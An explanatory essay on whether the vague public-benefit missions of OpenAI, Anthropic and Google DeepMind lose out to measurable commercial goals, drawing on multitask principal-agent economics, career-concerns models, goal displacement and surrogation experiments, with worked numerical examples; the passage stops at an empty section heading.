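# Vague mission statements and the drift toward measurable commercial goals

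## What is the argument that vague missions lose to commercial goals?

An organisation's mission is the purpose it says it exists to serve, whether in a charter, a certificate of incorporation, a tax filing or a public statement. Mission drift is a lasting shift in the organisation's activities away from that purpose, whether or not the wording changes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), all say they exist to benefit humanity, and all three work under commercial pressure. A common worry is that commercial goals will win. In one version of this worry, there is no agreed way to measure how much humanity is benefiting, while anyone can read the figures for revenue, users and valuation, so the company ends up basing its decisions on those figures even if nobody there is greedy or insincere.

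### The current missions

The three developers differ in legal form. A nonprofit must spend its money on its stated purpose and has no owners who may take its profits. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* explains that the board decides how to weigh those interests and what to report about the company's benefits and harms.

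OpenAI combines the two forms. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a PBC, OpenAI Group, and both have the same mission, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic's wording below comes from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed that October to sell shares to the public. Google DeepMind's comes from the page *Finding humour in AI* on its website.

| Developer | Mission in its own words | Legal form |
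|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | PBC under the control of a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | PBC; a trust, meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects some of its directors |
| Google DeepMind | "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Part of Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary for-profit corporation |

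Both companies have changed the wording of their missions. OpenAI removed language about safety, as Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic's 2021 certificate, which Willison (2026) quotes, had "cultural, social and technological improvement" where the present one has long-term benefit. Anthropic also uses looser wording in public. The web page announcing its share filing describes the company as "dedicated to securing its benefits and mitigating its risks", where "its" refers to AI (Anthropic, 2026).

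In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares the three companies' statements and finds them remarkably similar. She concludes that all three choose money over mission whenever the two are in tension.

### What the words leave open

Judging "benefit" requires a baseline and a way to weigh gains against harms. One could compare the present world with one without AI products, or with one where the same products arrived five years later after more testing, and the two comparisons could give opposite results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a proposal for more democratic governance of AI companies, points out that experts still dispute whether fast innovation or caution serves the public better. Even if they agreed, a company would have to work out how to turn the public interest into limits on its decisions.

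The word "humanity" leaves open how to weigh benefits to some people against harms to others. OpenAI's promise to benefit "all" of humanity could mean that the mission fails if even one translator loses her living to a chatbot and gets nothing in return, or it could mean that large gains to some people can outweigh losses to others. Either way, someone has to decide whether people not yet born count. OpenAI says in its Charter, a statement of principles, that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a duty of loyalty and care, such as the one a trustee owes to the person whose money she manages. That person can look at the accounts and object, but humanity as a whole has no obvious representative who could do the same.

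"Responsibly" describes conduct, while "benefit" describes a result. A developer could take every reasonable precaution and still do harm, or take none and avoid harm by luck. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both ideas in their missions, so anyone judging them would need to know which takes priority when they conflict. They would also need a standard for precaution, which could come from the law, rival companies' practices, or the developer's own earlier promises. OpenAI's mission has no word like "responsibly", so on its face only the outcome counts.

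"Long-term" appears only in Anthropic's sentence. The term needs a date, or at least a rate at which distant benefits count for less than present ones. Without either, a defender can justify any present harm by a larger future gain, and no observer can check the claim until that gain arrives. OpenAI's chief executive also reasons over long spans. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) explains the company's purchases of "huge amounts of compute [computing power] while our revenue is relatively small" by its belief in a future of universal prosperity. The explanation may be sincere and even correct, but it is hard to name a figure in OpenAI's accounts that would be evidence against it.

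OpenAI does define one other term in its mission, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter describes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Someone still has to judge when such systems exist, and until they do, the mission is, strictly speaking, neither met nor broken. Under the Charter, OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the intended outcome, so even failing to build AGI would not be a clear failure.

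### Revenue, users and valuation

Commercial results are measured in dollars, reported on a schedule and watched by outsiders. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before, but commentators treated this as a disappointment. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, marked the company down by about 4% on the news (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Some observers accused Anthropic of hiding the quarter's results because a filing made 26 days after the quarter ended didn't include them in full, a charge Mowshowitz rejects.

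Users and valuation get similar attention. In November 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put ChatGPT's claimed audience at more than 700 million people a week. OpenAI sought a valuation of up to $1 trillion when it filed to go public in June 2026, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026). The nonprofit that guards OpenAI's mission also has a commercial target, because it holds a warrant entitling it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

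The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward the mission, but it doesn't specify how to measure that progress. In September 2026, when the first report had not yet been published, the critics' group Not For Private Gain (2026) listed eight topics it wanted OpenAI to cover. All eight concern governance, such as when the safety committee has delayed a model or how many staff it has. None is a measure of benefit to humanity, which suggests that even close critics find the company's procedures easier to check than its results.

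Financial figures can conflict too. Rijo reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, while Mowshowitz calls the company profitable and cites a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the same months. Most of the loss, $72.4 billion, was a non-cash charge that arose because the company's stock had gone up in value. People who disagree about whether Anthropic made money can therefore trace their disagreement to an accounting rule, but there is no such rule to consult about whether it benefited humanity.

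### The argument in premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The mission has no agreed measure.
2. Commercial results do have agreed measures.
3. Organisations steer by what they can measure.
4. So decisions tilt toward commercial results, even when nobody intends it.

A vague sentence in a charter is not enough to show that the mission has no agreed measure, because a company can publish measures alongside it. Anthropic has tried to do this in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026), which defines success against its charter under five headings, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. The foreword includes many numbers. For example, security teams used Claude, Anthropic's model, to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and an aid project in Burkina Faso used it to build dashboards that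 flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases.

The mission therefore has some measures, but it is unclear whether anyone besides Anthropic accepts them. Anthropic chose both the headings and the examples. A count of flaws that defenders found leaves out any that attackers found with similar tools. Experts cited in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report (Ortutay, 2026), say the company also has wide leeway over how to measure its benefit to society. The premise would gain support if informed outsiders reached different verdicts from the same facts, but lose support if they adopted Anthropic's five headings and used them to mark the company down.

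The filings already described are nearly enough to show that commercial results have agreed measures. It is much harder to show that organisations guide their decisions by what they can measure. Because this is a general claim about behaviour, testing it requires experiments or field studies that change only how measurable a task is and record where people put their effort. A correlation between what organisations measure and what they pursue would be weak evidence, since they also choose to measure what they already care about.

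Supporting the conclusion requires cases in which mission and revenue conflicted. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly. The argument also needs evidence of how people inside the company reasoned, because "even when nobody intends it" distinguishes it from a plain charge of profit-seeking. Comparing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cannot show the effect of vagueness, since their missions are about equally vague. Lévesque compares their legal structures, which do vary.

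The argument also has a gap, because its conclusion is only a problem if commercial success and the mission sometimes conflict, and the companies have often said that the two support each other. Anthropic's founders believed that safety and social benefit "go hand in hand with profits and commercial success", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). On this view, revenue is a proxy for the mission, a measurable substitute for something that people cannot measure directly. The view has some merit, because people tend to pay for tools that help them.

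The standard objection is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. An AI company might measure its usefulness by paid subscriptions. Subscriptions and usefulness may rise together while staff simply try to improve the product. But once managers earn bonuses on subscriptions, they can also raise the number by making the assistant more flattering or the cancel button harder to find.

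### Broad, ambiguous and hard to measure

Critics who call a mission vague may mean that it is broad, ambiguous, or hard to measure. "Reduce deaths from every cause" is broad, but people agree on what a death is and governments count them. A mission is ambiguous if people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the organisation has met it. For example, one person may think faster AI progress benefits humanity while another thinks slower progress does.

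A mission can also be clear but hard to measure. "Never release a model that helps someone start a pandemic" leaves little doubt about what failure would be, but ten years without a pandemic would not show how close the company had come to causing one. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The threshold and time limit make this clause far more definite than the mission it serves. But the probability can't be measured directly, so applying the clause would still depend on someone's estimate.

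"Benefit humanity" is broad, ambiguous and hard to measure, and each problem has a different remedy. A company can deal with breadth by ranking its priorities, and with ambiguity by defining its terms. If the problem is measurement, the company needs better evidence or a trusted judge, because rewording the mission will not help. The argument set out in premises depends on the lack of an agreed measure, which can result from ambiguity or from the difficulty of observing the outcome. Breadth alone does not cause it, so a critic who objects only that a mission covers too much has not yet given a reason to expect it to lose to revenue.

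### Other explanations, and the case for breadth

Mission drift could have causes that have little to do with wording, most obviously the need for money. OpenAI writes in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it estimated in 2019 that AGI would cost about $10 billion, far more than donations could supply, and gives this as its reason for bringing in investors. Lévesque's account also centres on capital. If the need for capital is the main cause, drift should follow fundraising and ease once a company can pay its own way. That may be far off even for a rich company. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power.

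Competition is another possible explanation for the drift. The Charter warns of a late race toward AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions", and Kreps asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will loosen their models' guardrails as Chinese rivals offer models that answer almost anything. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

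The preferences of the people in charge also matter. Kreps describes a Silicon Valley bubble whose members "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". If leaders sincerely equate their company's growth with the public good, a better measure would change little unless it also changed their minds. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review one year after the company's restructuring, blames board-level incentives. Almost the same people sit on the nonprofit's board, which owes its duty to the mission, and the PBC's board, which has investors to satisfy. The Collective Intelligence Project points to the startup form itself, which is expected to end in a sale or a stock market listing.

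None of these rules out the argument from measurement. The need for money may push a company toward commercial goals, while a mission that nobody can measure lets it drift without anyone being able to say when it did. The argument then reduces to the narrower claim that, under equal financial pressure, an organisation with a measurable mission drifts less than one without. If that is false, drifting companies happen to have vague missions, but the vagueness doesn't make them drift more.

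Some defenders think a broad mission is better. Adaptability is one of Altman's five principles for OpenAI, and he says he can imagine periods when the company would have to trade some user empowerment, another of the principles, for more resilience against new risks. As an example of learning, he cites GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI was once nervous about releasing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but he now calls that worry misplaced. If OpenAI had written a ban on such releases into its mission, it would have bound itself to a judgement its leaders later rejected. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* likewise presents the public benefit corporation form as a source of "legal latitude" for the board. Altman promises that OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its principles change. Outsiders would then know that a change had happened, but because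 the five principles have no fixed ranking, they would not know from this whether the company had learned something or had drifted.

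## Why would a measurable goal crowd out an unmeasurable one?

Economists use the term "multitask problem" for the difficulty of motivating someone who has several tasks when an employer can measure only some of them well. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard treatment. People have limited attention and give more of it to work that earns a reward, and an employer can reward only results it can observe. A company could therefore come to prioritize revenue without anyone deciding to abandon its mission. However, the same model implies that a sensible employer would weaken the reward for revenue, so it does not by itself predict that revenue will crowd out the mission.

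One of the paper's examples is a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to drill the basic skills that appear in tests. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

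### The model step by step

An owner hires a manager to work on several tasks. The manager decides how much attention to give each one. The owner cannot see this decision, only signals such as sales figures or test scores. Each signal is the expected result of the manager's attention plus a random error, which is larger for tasks that are harder to measure and effectively infinite for a task that nobody can measure.

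The owner pays a fixed wage plus a set rate for each unit of each signal. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in earlier work that this straight-line scheme is the best one, under their assumptions, when the manager can adjust her effort as results come in, though many real bonuses have thresholds. Acemoglu (2024), in *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lecture 5*, gives the loose intuition that any other scheme distorts the manager's incentives after some run of results. For example, a manager who passes her bonus threshold in October has little reason to work hard in November.

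The manager's payoff is

CE = αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

CE stands for "certainty equivalent", the sure sum of money that the manager would find as attractive as her uncertain pay minus the cost of her effort. The other symbols are:

- t, the amounts of attention she gives to each task
- μ(t), the signals that this attention produces on average
- α, the pay rates for each signal, so that αᵀμ(t) is her expected performance pay
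- β, her fixed wage
- C(t), the personal cost to her of the effort
- r, her dislike of risk
- Σ, the size of the measurement errors and the extent to which they move together, so that αᵀΣα is the variance of her pay

The last term is the cost of noisy measurement. If a bonus depends on a noisy signal, the manager's pay varies for reasons outside her control, and the owner has to compensate her for that risk. Doubling the pay rates quadruples this cost.

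With a single task, Acemoglu gives the best pay rate as 1/(1 + rcσ²) of the value of the extra output, where σ² is the variance of the error and c is how steeply the cost of effort rises. If rcσ² equals 1, the manager should keep half of each extra dollar she brings in.

When a second task draws on the same attention, a manager who can move hours freely between the two will do both only if they pay the same rate. If the owner needs both done, the best common rate is 1/(1 + rc(σ₁² + σ₂²)). If rcσ₁² is 1 and the owner can measure the second task perfectly, the best rate is still one half. If the second task becomes harder to measure, so that rcσ₂² rises to 8, the best rate for both tasks falls to a tenth, although the first is as easy to measure as before. If the owner can't measure the second task at all, the rate falls to zero and the manager should receive a fixed wage.

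Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Delays are common and easy to measure, but a contractor who hurries may neglect details that the homeowner can't easily check. Contracts for commercial buildings often do reward punctuality, and Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to the buyers' greater ability to specify and monitor quality. When the job is worthless without the unmeasured part of the work, the best contract in the model pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

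The tasks do not have to be perfect substitutes for the problem to arise. If the owner can measure task 1 but not task 2, and wants some of both, the best rate for task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the owner of a little more attention to each task. C₁₂ measures how much harder attention to one task makes further attention to the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the manager does more of it. Let task 1 be commerce, with a perfect measure (σ₁² = 0), and task 2 the mission. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.8, the manager should receive only 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. If the mission is worth twice as much (B₂ = 2), the formula gives −0.6, a penalty for revenue. The manager could avoid a penalty by holding back sales, so if she can do that without loss to herself, the owner's best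 option is to pay no commission.

If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks make each other easier, and a reward for commercial work encourages mission work too. Anthropic's founders expected safety and commercial success to go together, and this is one way they could be right. But the formula includes only how the tasks interact in the manager's costs, not in the owner's benefits, so it isn't enough for the company to gain more from having both. Work on one task has to make the other easier for the person doing it. That would be true of a researcher who learns how a model fails while fixing it for customers, but not of someone choosing between another month of testing and an earlier launch.

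### A worked example

Suppose a manager has 100 units of attention to divide between the mission and commerce. Spending m units on the mission yields 10√m, and spending c units on commerce yields 10√c, so each extra unit spent on a goal adds less than the one before. The owner values both results equally, and the manager divides her attention in whatever way pays her the most.

| Reward for mission results, relative to commercial results | m | c | Mission yield | Commercial yield | Total |
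|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One quarter | 6 | 94 | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| One half | 20 | 80 | 45 | 89 | 134 |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 71 | 71 | 141 |

An even split yields 141, the most that 100 units can produce. If the owner rewards commerce alone, the manager drops the mission and the total falls to 100. But commercial yield rises from 71 to 100, so anyone who looks only at the commercial figures will see an improvement.

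The owner might reward mission results at only a quarter of the commercial rate because the available measure is noisy. The manager then splits her attention so that one more unit would earn her the same reward in either task, which happens when c is 16 times m. She gives the mission only about 6 units, but this recovers half the loss. The calculation assumes that she can't inflate the mission measure without doing the work, an assumption that formal models of proxy failure drop.

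The owner could also pay a fixed wage and ask for an even split. Without a bonus, the manager has no reason to refuse, but she may do less work overall. If her total attention falls to T, an even split yields 20√(T/2), which is more than 100 when T is above 50. Fixed pay therefore beats a commerce-only bonus even if she does little more than half as much work. It beats the quarter-rate scheme only if she keeps up more than about 74 units of attention.

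These thresholds depend on how much the owner values the mission. If the owner valued each mission result half as much, fixed pay with the best split would beat the commercial bonus only above 80 units. An owner who thinks the mission matters little, or who expects staff without bonuses to make little effort, could reasonably choose the bonus.

### Why an employer might reward the wrong thing

In the model, an owner who values both tasks considers how the manager will respond when setting pay, and some real companies seem to do the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research that found electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. McDonald's and Burger King franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit.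 The paper's explanation is that a franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, whereas an employed manager with a sales bonus might neglect it.

Commercial goals can crowd out a mission in this way only if the people who set the rewards misjudge their effects or care less about the mission than they say. Sociologists wrote about similar failures before economists did. They use the term "goal displacement" when a means or a lesser goal replaces the original one, as when an official comes to follow rules for their own sake. *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* (Warner and Havens, 1968) connected this displacement to intangible goals, and "benefit humanity" is an intangible goal.

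*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, collects cases in which people got the behaviour they rewarded instead of the behaviour they wanted. Universities hope for good teaching but reward professors almost entirely for research, which is easier to document and counts for more with other universities. An insurance company tried to reward accurate payment of surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" because customers complained about underpayment but seldom about overpayment.

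Kerr blames some of these failures on managers' fascination with simple, quantifiable standards and their tendency to overrate the visible parts of a job. Either habit could lead a well-meaning board to reward revenue growth while hoping for public benefit. He also suggests hypocrisy, since the people who set the rewards may be getting the behaviour they privately want. That would undermine the claim that drift happens "even when nobody intends it". Pay records alone couldn't show which explanation is right, because a well-meaning board and a hypocritical one could approve the same bonus plan.

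Kerr distinguishes official goals from operative ones. Official goals, such as "All Americans are entitled to health care", are vague enough to offend nobody. Operative goals specify where the money will come from and which other goals will get lower priority, so fewer people accept them. A politician who needs a majority therefore has a reason to stay vague until after the election. An AI company that needs the goodwill of investors, staff and regulators has a similar reason to promise benefits to humanity without naming what it would give up to provide them. On this account, better measuring tools would not remove the company's reason to be vague.

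### When outsiders judge performance

Besides bonuses, officials and executives care about their reputations with future employers, voters or investors, which economists call "career concerns". In Holmstrom's 1982 model, performance equals talent plus effort, nobody knows how talented the manager is, and her next wage depends on employers' best guess of her talent. She works hard to look talented, even though employers expect this and aren't fooled.

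In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) describes joint work with Mathias Dewatripont that models performance as talent multiplied by effort. Results therefore reveal talent only if the person was trying. If observers assume that nobody tries at a task, they ignore the results, so nobody gains by trying and the assumption comes true. The opposite assumption is also self-fulfilling, because the results then affect reputations and people make an effort. Tirole's example is students who could study mathematics or Latin, which are equally difficult and equally worthwhile. If universities select by mathematics grades, students neglect Latin, and their Latin grades then say little about their ability.

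In an AI company, revenue could be like mathematics and benefit to humanity like Latin. If investors and recruiters treat revenue growth as evidence of talent, ambitious managers will work on growth, and so it will remain good evidence. Benefit to humanity could then be neglected even if everyone agreed that it was just as important. This could happen without any contract or bonus, so removing sales bonuses might change less than the multitask model suggests.

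Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The economics of career concerns, part II*, apply a multitask version of this reasoning to government agencies. They find that officials have weaker incentives when an agency pursues several missions, and weaker still when the mission is "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are uncertain which goal the agency is pursuing.

Tirole explains why in his earlier lecture. Suppose half of an agency's officials concentrate on one goal and half on another, and outsiders can't tell who is doing which. An official who succeeds at the first goal doesn't get full credit, because outsiders aren't sure she was aiming at it. If she fails, she avoids some blame, because she may have been working on the other goal. With less to gain from success or lose from failure, she makes less effort. An AI company that delays a model by six months might be in a similar position.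 If outsiders don't know whether it puts safety or rapid access first, they can't tell whether the delay was an achievement or a failure.

A fuzzy mission by itself leads to less effort, so a charity with a fuzzy mission and no commercial business might simply become lazy. To explain why the remaining effort goes toward revenue, we also need a rival goal that outsiders can judge clearly, as in the example of mathematics and Latin.

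Tirole (2023) applies the same reasoning in *Socially Responsible Agencies* to whether central banks should fight climate change and competition authorities should pursue wider social aims. He sums up the 1999 result, that giving an agency more tasks typically reduces its total effort, as "grasp all, lose all." An agency with several missions can also excuse failure at one by claiming it was pursuing another. Tirole also warns of "mission substitution," in which an agency diverts limited resources from its core work to newer missions that matter to politicians with influence over its leaders' careers. If investors have similar influence over the leaders of an AI company, its resources could shift toward commercial work in the same way.

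Tirole suspects, however, that companies pursuing social goals differ from agencies with such goals, because company managers have more of their own money at stake and their boards may supervise them more strictly. He admits there is very little evidence on this. A manager's financial stake may also work against the mission, since the payout usually depends on the company's commercial value.

### Wilson's case for critical tasks

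The political scientist J. Q. Wilson reached a similar view by studying how agencies work. In his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, as Tirole recounts, he argued that agencies should avoid vague objectives and define a set of critical tasks. A clear mission helps an agency build a culture and hire suitable specialists. One of his examples of a successful agency is the US Social Security Administration, whose staff knew they had to pay benefits accurately and on time.

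Wilson also observed that officials with a vague mission sometimes choose a clearer one for themselves. From 1898, Gifford Pinchot turned the US forestry service toward managing forests, rather than just studying them and teaching people about their uses. Prison officers put most of their energy into controlling inmates, whether their official mission is rehabilitation or deterrence. A commercial target did not displace the mission in either case. The prison officers focused on control because it was a more pressing daily problem than the stated purpose, and an AI company's staff might likewise be absorbed by keeping servers running or beating a rival's test scores.

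Wilson acknowledged that critical tasks have a drawback, because an agency with a strong sense of mission gives little attention to anything outside it. Diplomats took little interest in embassy security, and admirals who had made their careers on aircraft carriers did not press for more minesweepers. If an AI company defined its critical task as preventing catastrophic misuse, it might do that well and neglect its products' effects on employment.

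Narrow missions can also fail when circumstances change. Tirole accepts that central banks were right to go beyond their usual role during banking and government debt crises when politicians were deadlocked. But he does not think this excuses expanding their role to climate change and inequality, which are no longer unforeseen. By the same test, an AI company would have more room to improvise on a new danger than on one it had been discussing for years.

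### If staff care about the mission

Many people who work on AI safety presumably care about it, and the multitask model allows for such motivation, unlike the simplest economic models, which assume that workers want money and dislike effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, and that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking without a bonus. Without this assumption, fixed pay could not work. In Acemoglu's version, if even the first hour on an unmeasured task is a burden, no pay scheme based on the measured task will get the manager to do it.

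At the opposite extreme, the manager and the owner have exactly the same objective. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that performance pay should then be zero, because the manager will already do what the owner wants. A commercial bonus would only pull her away from that objective.

Most people are probably somewhere in between, and the worked example can be adapted to them. Suppose the manager receives no reward for the mission but cares about its results as much as she cares about her commercial bonus. She splits her attention evenly, and the total is 141. Now suppose the bonus for each commercial result becomes four times as large, perhaps because she is paid in shares and their price has risen. She cares about the mission as much as before, but a commercial result is now worth four times as much to her as a mission result. She therefore gives the mission about 6 units of attention instead of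 50, and the total falls to 121. This gives some support to the idea that a company can drift without greed or insincerity, though it would not apply to someone who treats safety as a fixed limit and refuses to trade it for money.

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models workers who value their organisation's success for its own sake. A worker's effort equals her bonus plus the value she places on success. When she has no attractive job offers elsewhere, the best bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the organisation and what it is worth to her, or zero if it is worth more to her. Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the organisation. A worker who places no value on it should get a bonus of 0.3 and will supply 0.3 units of effort. A worker who values it at 0.2 should get a bonus of only 0.2 but will supply 0.4 units of effort.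 An organisation can therefore get more work for smaller bonuses by hiring people who share its mission.

But attractive outside offers push the bonus up again, because the organisation has to pay enough to keep the worker, even if her motivation means she will accept somewhat less. Besley and Ghatak's model has only one task, so a larger bonus can't divert effort from other tasks. If an AI company has to match its rivals' offers with commercial bonuses or shares, the multitask problem returns even among committed staff. Raising fixed salaries instead would avoid this but require more cash.

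Hiring for commitment has another drawback. Besley and Ghatak warn that staff who are well matched to a mission may resist changes to it, making reform harder. A vague mission might reduce that resistance by attracting people who interpret it differently. For example, two researchers who both want to benefit humanity may disagree about whether to release a model at all. But the organization would then lose some of the benefit of matching.

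Kerr accepts that some employees will do good work without a reward, but says that the employer is then only "a fortunate bystander". He thinks the formal reward system should support the behaviour an organisation wants, so that staff don't have to work against the system to do it. Some people may also come to treat a measure as the goal itself, which is called surrogation. Personal commitment may protect less against surrogation than against a poor reward system.

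### Remedies other than better measurement

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) cites Kerr's article as an early warning but finds that it offers few alternatives. His own 1991 paper with Milgrom offers several that do not require measuring the mission.

One way to protect an unmeasurable goal is to weaken commercial rewards. Holmström learned this partly from his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, where he tried to make factories compete for investment funds as they would in a market. He now considers such attempts generally misguided and says that strong financial incentives inside firms can be "very dysfunctional". MIT Sloan reported his advice as "Don't incentivize competing tasks". An AI company could follow it by paying the people who decide on releases a salary that does not depend on sales, though it would be harder to weaken the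 incentive from shares they already own.

An employer can also divide tasks between workers by how easy the tasks are to measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is best to give all the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the others to a colleague, with weaker rewards and a lighter workload, even if the two are equally able. In the worked example, one manager could spend 50 units on commerce for a commission and produce 71. A colleague on fixed pay, with another 50 units for the mission, would need to use only about 9 of them to bring the total above 100.

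According to the paper, its model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide work. For example, a factory worker who controls the speed of production also controls its quality. Similarly, a safety team and a sales team can have separate budgets and bonuses, but the launch date of a new product affects them both. Whoever sets that date has to balance safety against sales, so separating the teams moves the multitask problem up to the chief executive or the board.

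The remaining option is to restrict the competing activity. A ban is often easier to enforce than a limit, according to Holmstrom and Milgrom. An office can forbid personal telephone calls, but it would struggle to check that they took up no more than 2% of working hours. In their model, restrictions should be tighter where performance is harder to measure and reward, and they use this result to defend bureaucratic rules. It can even be right to ban the more valuable of two side activities if it would absorb too much attention. An AI company might therefore stay out of a profitable and useful business, such as companion chatbots, because it would draw researchers away from safety work. Its board could check compliance by looking at the product list, without estimating how much the company had benefited humanity.

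## Do experiments and field studies bear the argument out?

Experiments show that people often favour what they can count, even when they have no money to gain from it. In one series, switching which side of a trade-off was expressed as a number changed the share of people who picked an option by 12 to 22 percentage points. But the participants were choosing hotels, interns and charities, and none had to weigh an aim as vague as "benefit humanity" against a company's revenue. Studies of real organisations come closer, but they mostly measure performance rather than whether an organisation has drifted from its mission.

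### Treating the measure as the goal

Surrogation, in which people treat a measure as the goal, is easy to confuse with gaming. SF Magazine's *Let Me Explain!* gives the example of technicians whose employer wants fast, reliable repairs but counts the tickets they close per shift. If a high count earns a technician a bonus and she closes tickets without fixing anything to get it, she is gaming the count and probably knows it. If she has come to believe that closing many tickets is good service, she has surrogated.

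The distinction between gaming and surrogation matters because the argument is that drift can happen without greed or insincerity. Unlike gaming, which requires someone to put her own interests first, surrogation can happen to someone who is trying to serve the goal.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. Managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal surrogated more than managers whose pay depended on several. The researchers had predicted this from a psychological theory that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one. A manager might answer "Is the score up?" instead of "Is our strategy working?" Using several measures may make this substitution less tempting because no single number represents the whole goal.

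Surrogation may not require pay tied to the measure. According to *Surrogation*, a seminar paper on a later experiment, managers surrogated when they simply had a measure in front of them, with no money attached. The paper's explanation is that surrogating takes less mental effort than remembering that the measure is only a stand-in. If this carries over to AI companies, a fixed salary would not fully protect a researcher who sees a chart of weekly users every morning.

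In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this effort by scanning people's brains as they read phrases about measures and phrases about strategy. Regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to the measures than to the strategy. More brain activity and slower answers were associated with less surrogation, which fits the idea that people can avoid the mistake by thinking harder. But this is a correlation, and careful people might take longer and also surrogate less for some other reason, in which case telling everyone to slow down would achieve little.

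### A test with a water plant

In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. Each worker chose one of nine plans for cutting costs, and the plans that saved more money left the water less clean. All nine were within the acceptable range, but the workers read that less clean water could seriously affect people who were very old, very young or ill. Half the workers earned a fixed $5. The other half earned 20% of the plant's savings, in an experimental currency that Akinyele converted into dollars.

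The average choice was 4.6 with fixed pay and 7.0 with the bonus, on a scale from 1 to 9 where higher numbers meant bigger savings. The gap is about one standard deviation, which is large by the usual conventions.

Akinyele interprets this as surrogation, but a simpler explanation is that the bonus paid people to accept worse water, and some may have done so knowingly. Water quality was also measured, as the number of microorganisms per billion gallons, and this did not protect it. The result therefore supports the multitask model, in which people put their effort into what is rewarded, better than it supports the claim that people drift toward whatever they can measure. By the same logic, an AI company could publish excellent measures of its mission and still neglect it if its managers' pay depended on revenue.

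The experiment also varied the culture of the city council. Some workers read that the council was rigid and wanted the largest savings the standards allowed. Others read that it was flexible and would consider a consultant's warnings. The average choice was 6.0 under the rigid council and 5.6 under the flexible one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this is weak evidence that culture makes no difference. With only 40 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be as large as one and a half points. Reading a few sentences about an imaginary council is also a poor substitute for working in a real organization for years.

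### How gaming can turn into belief

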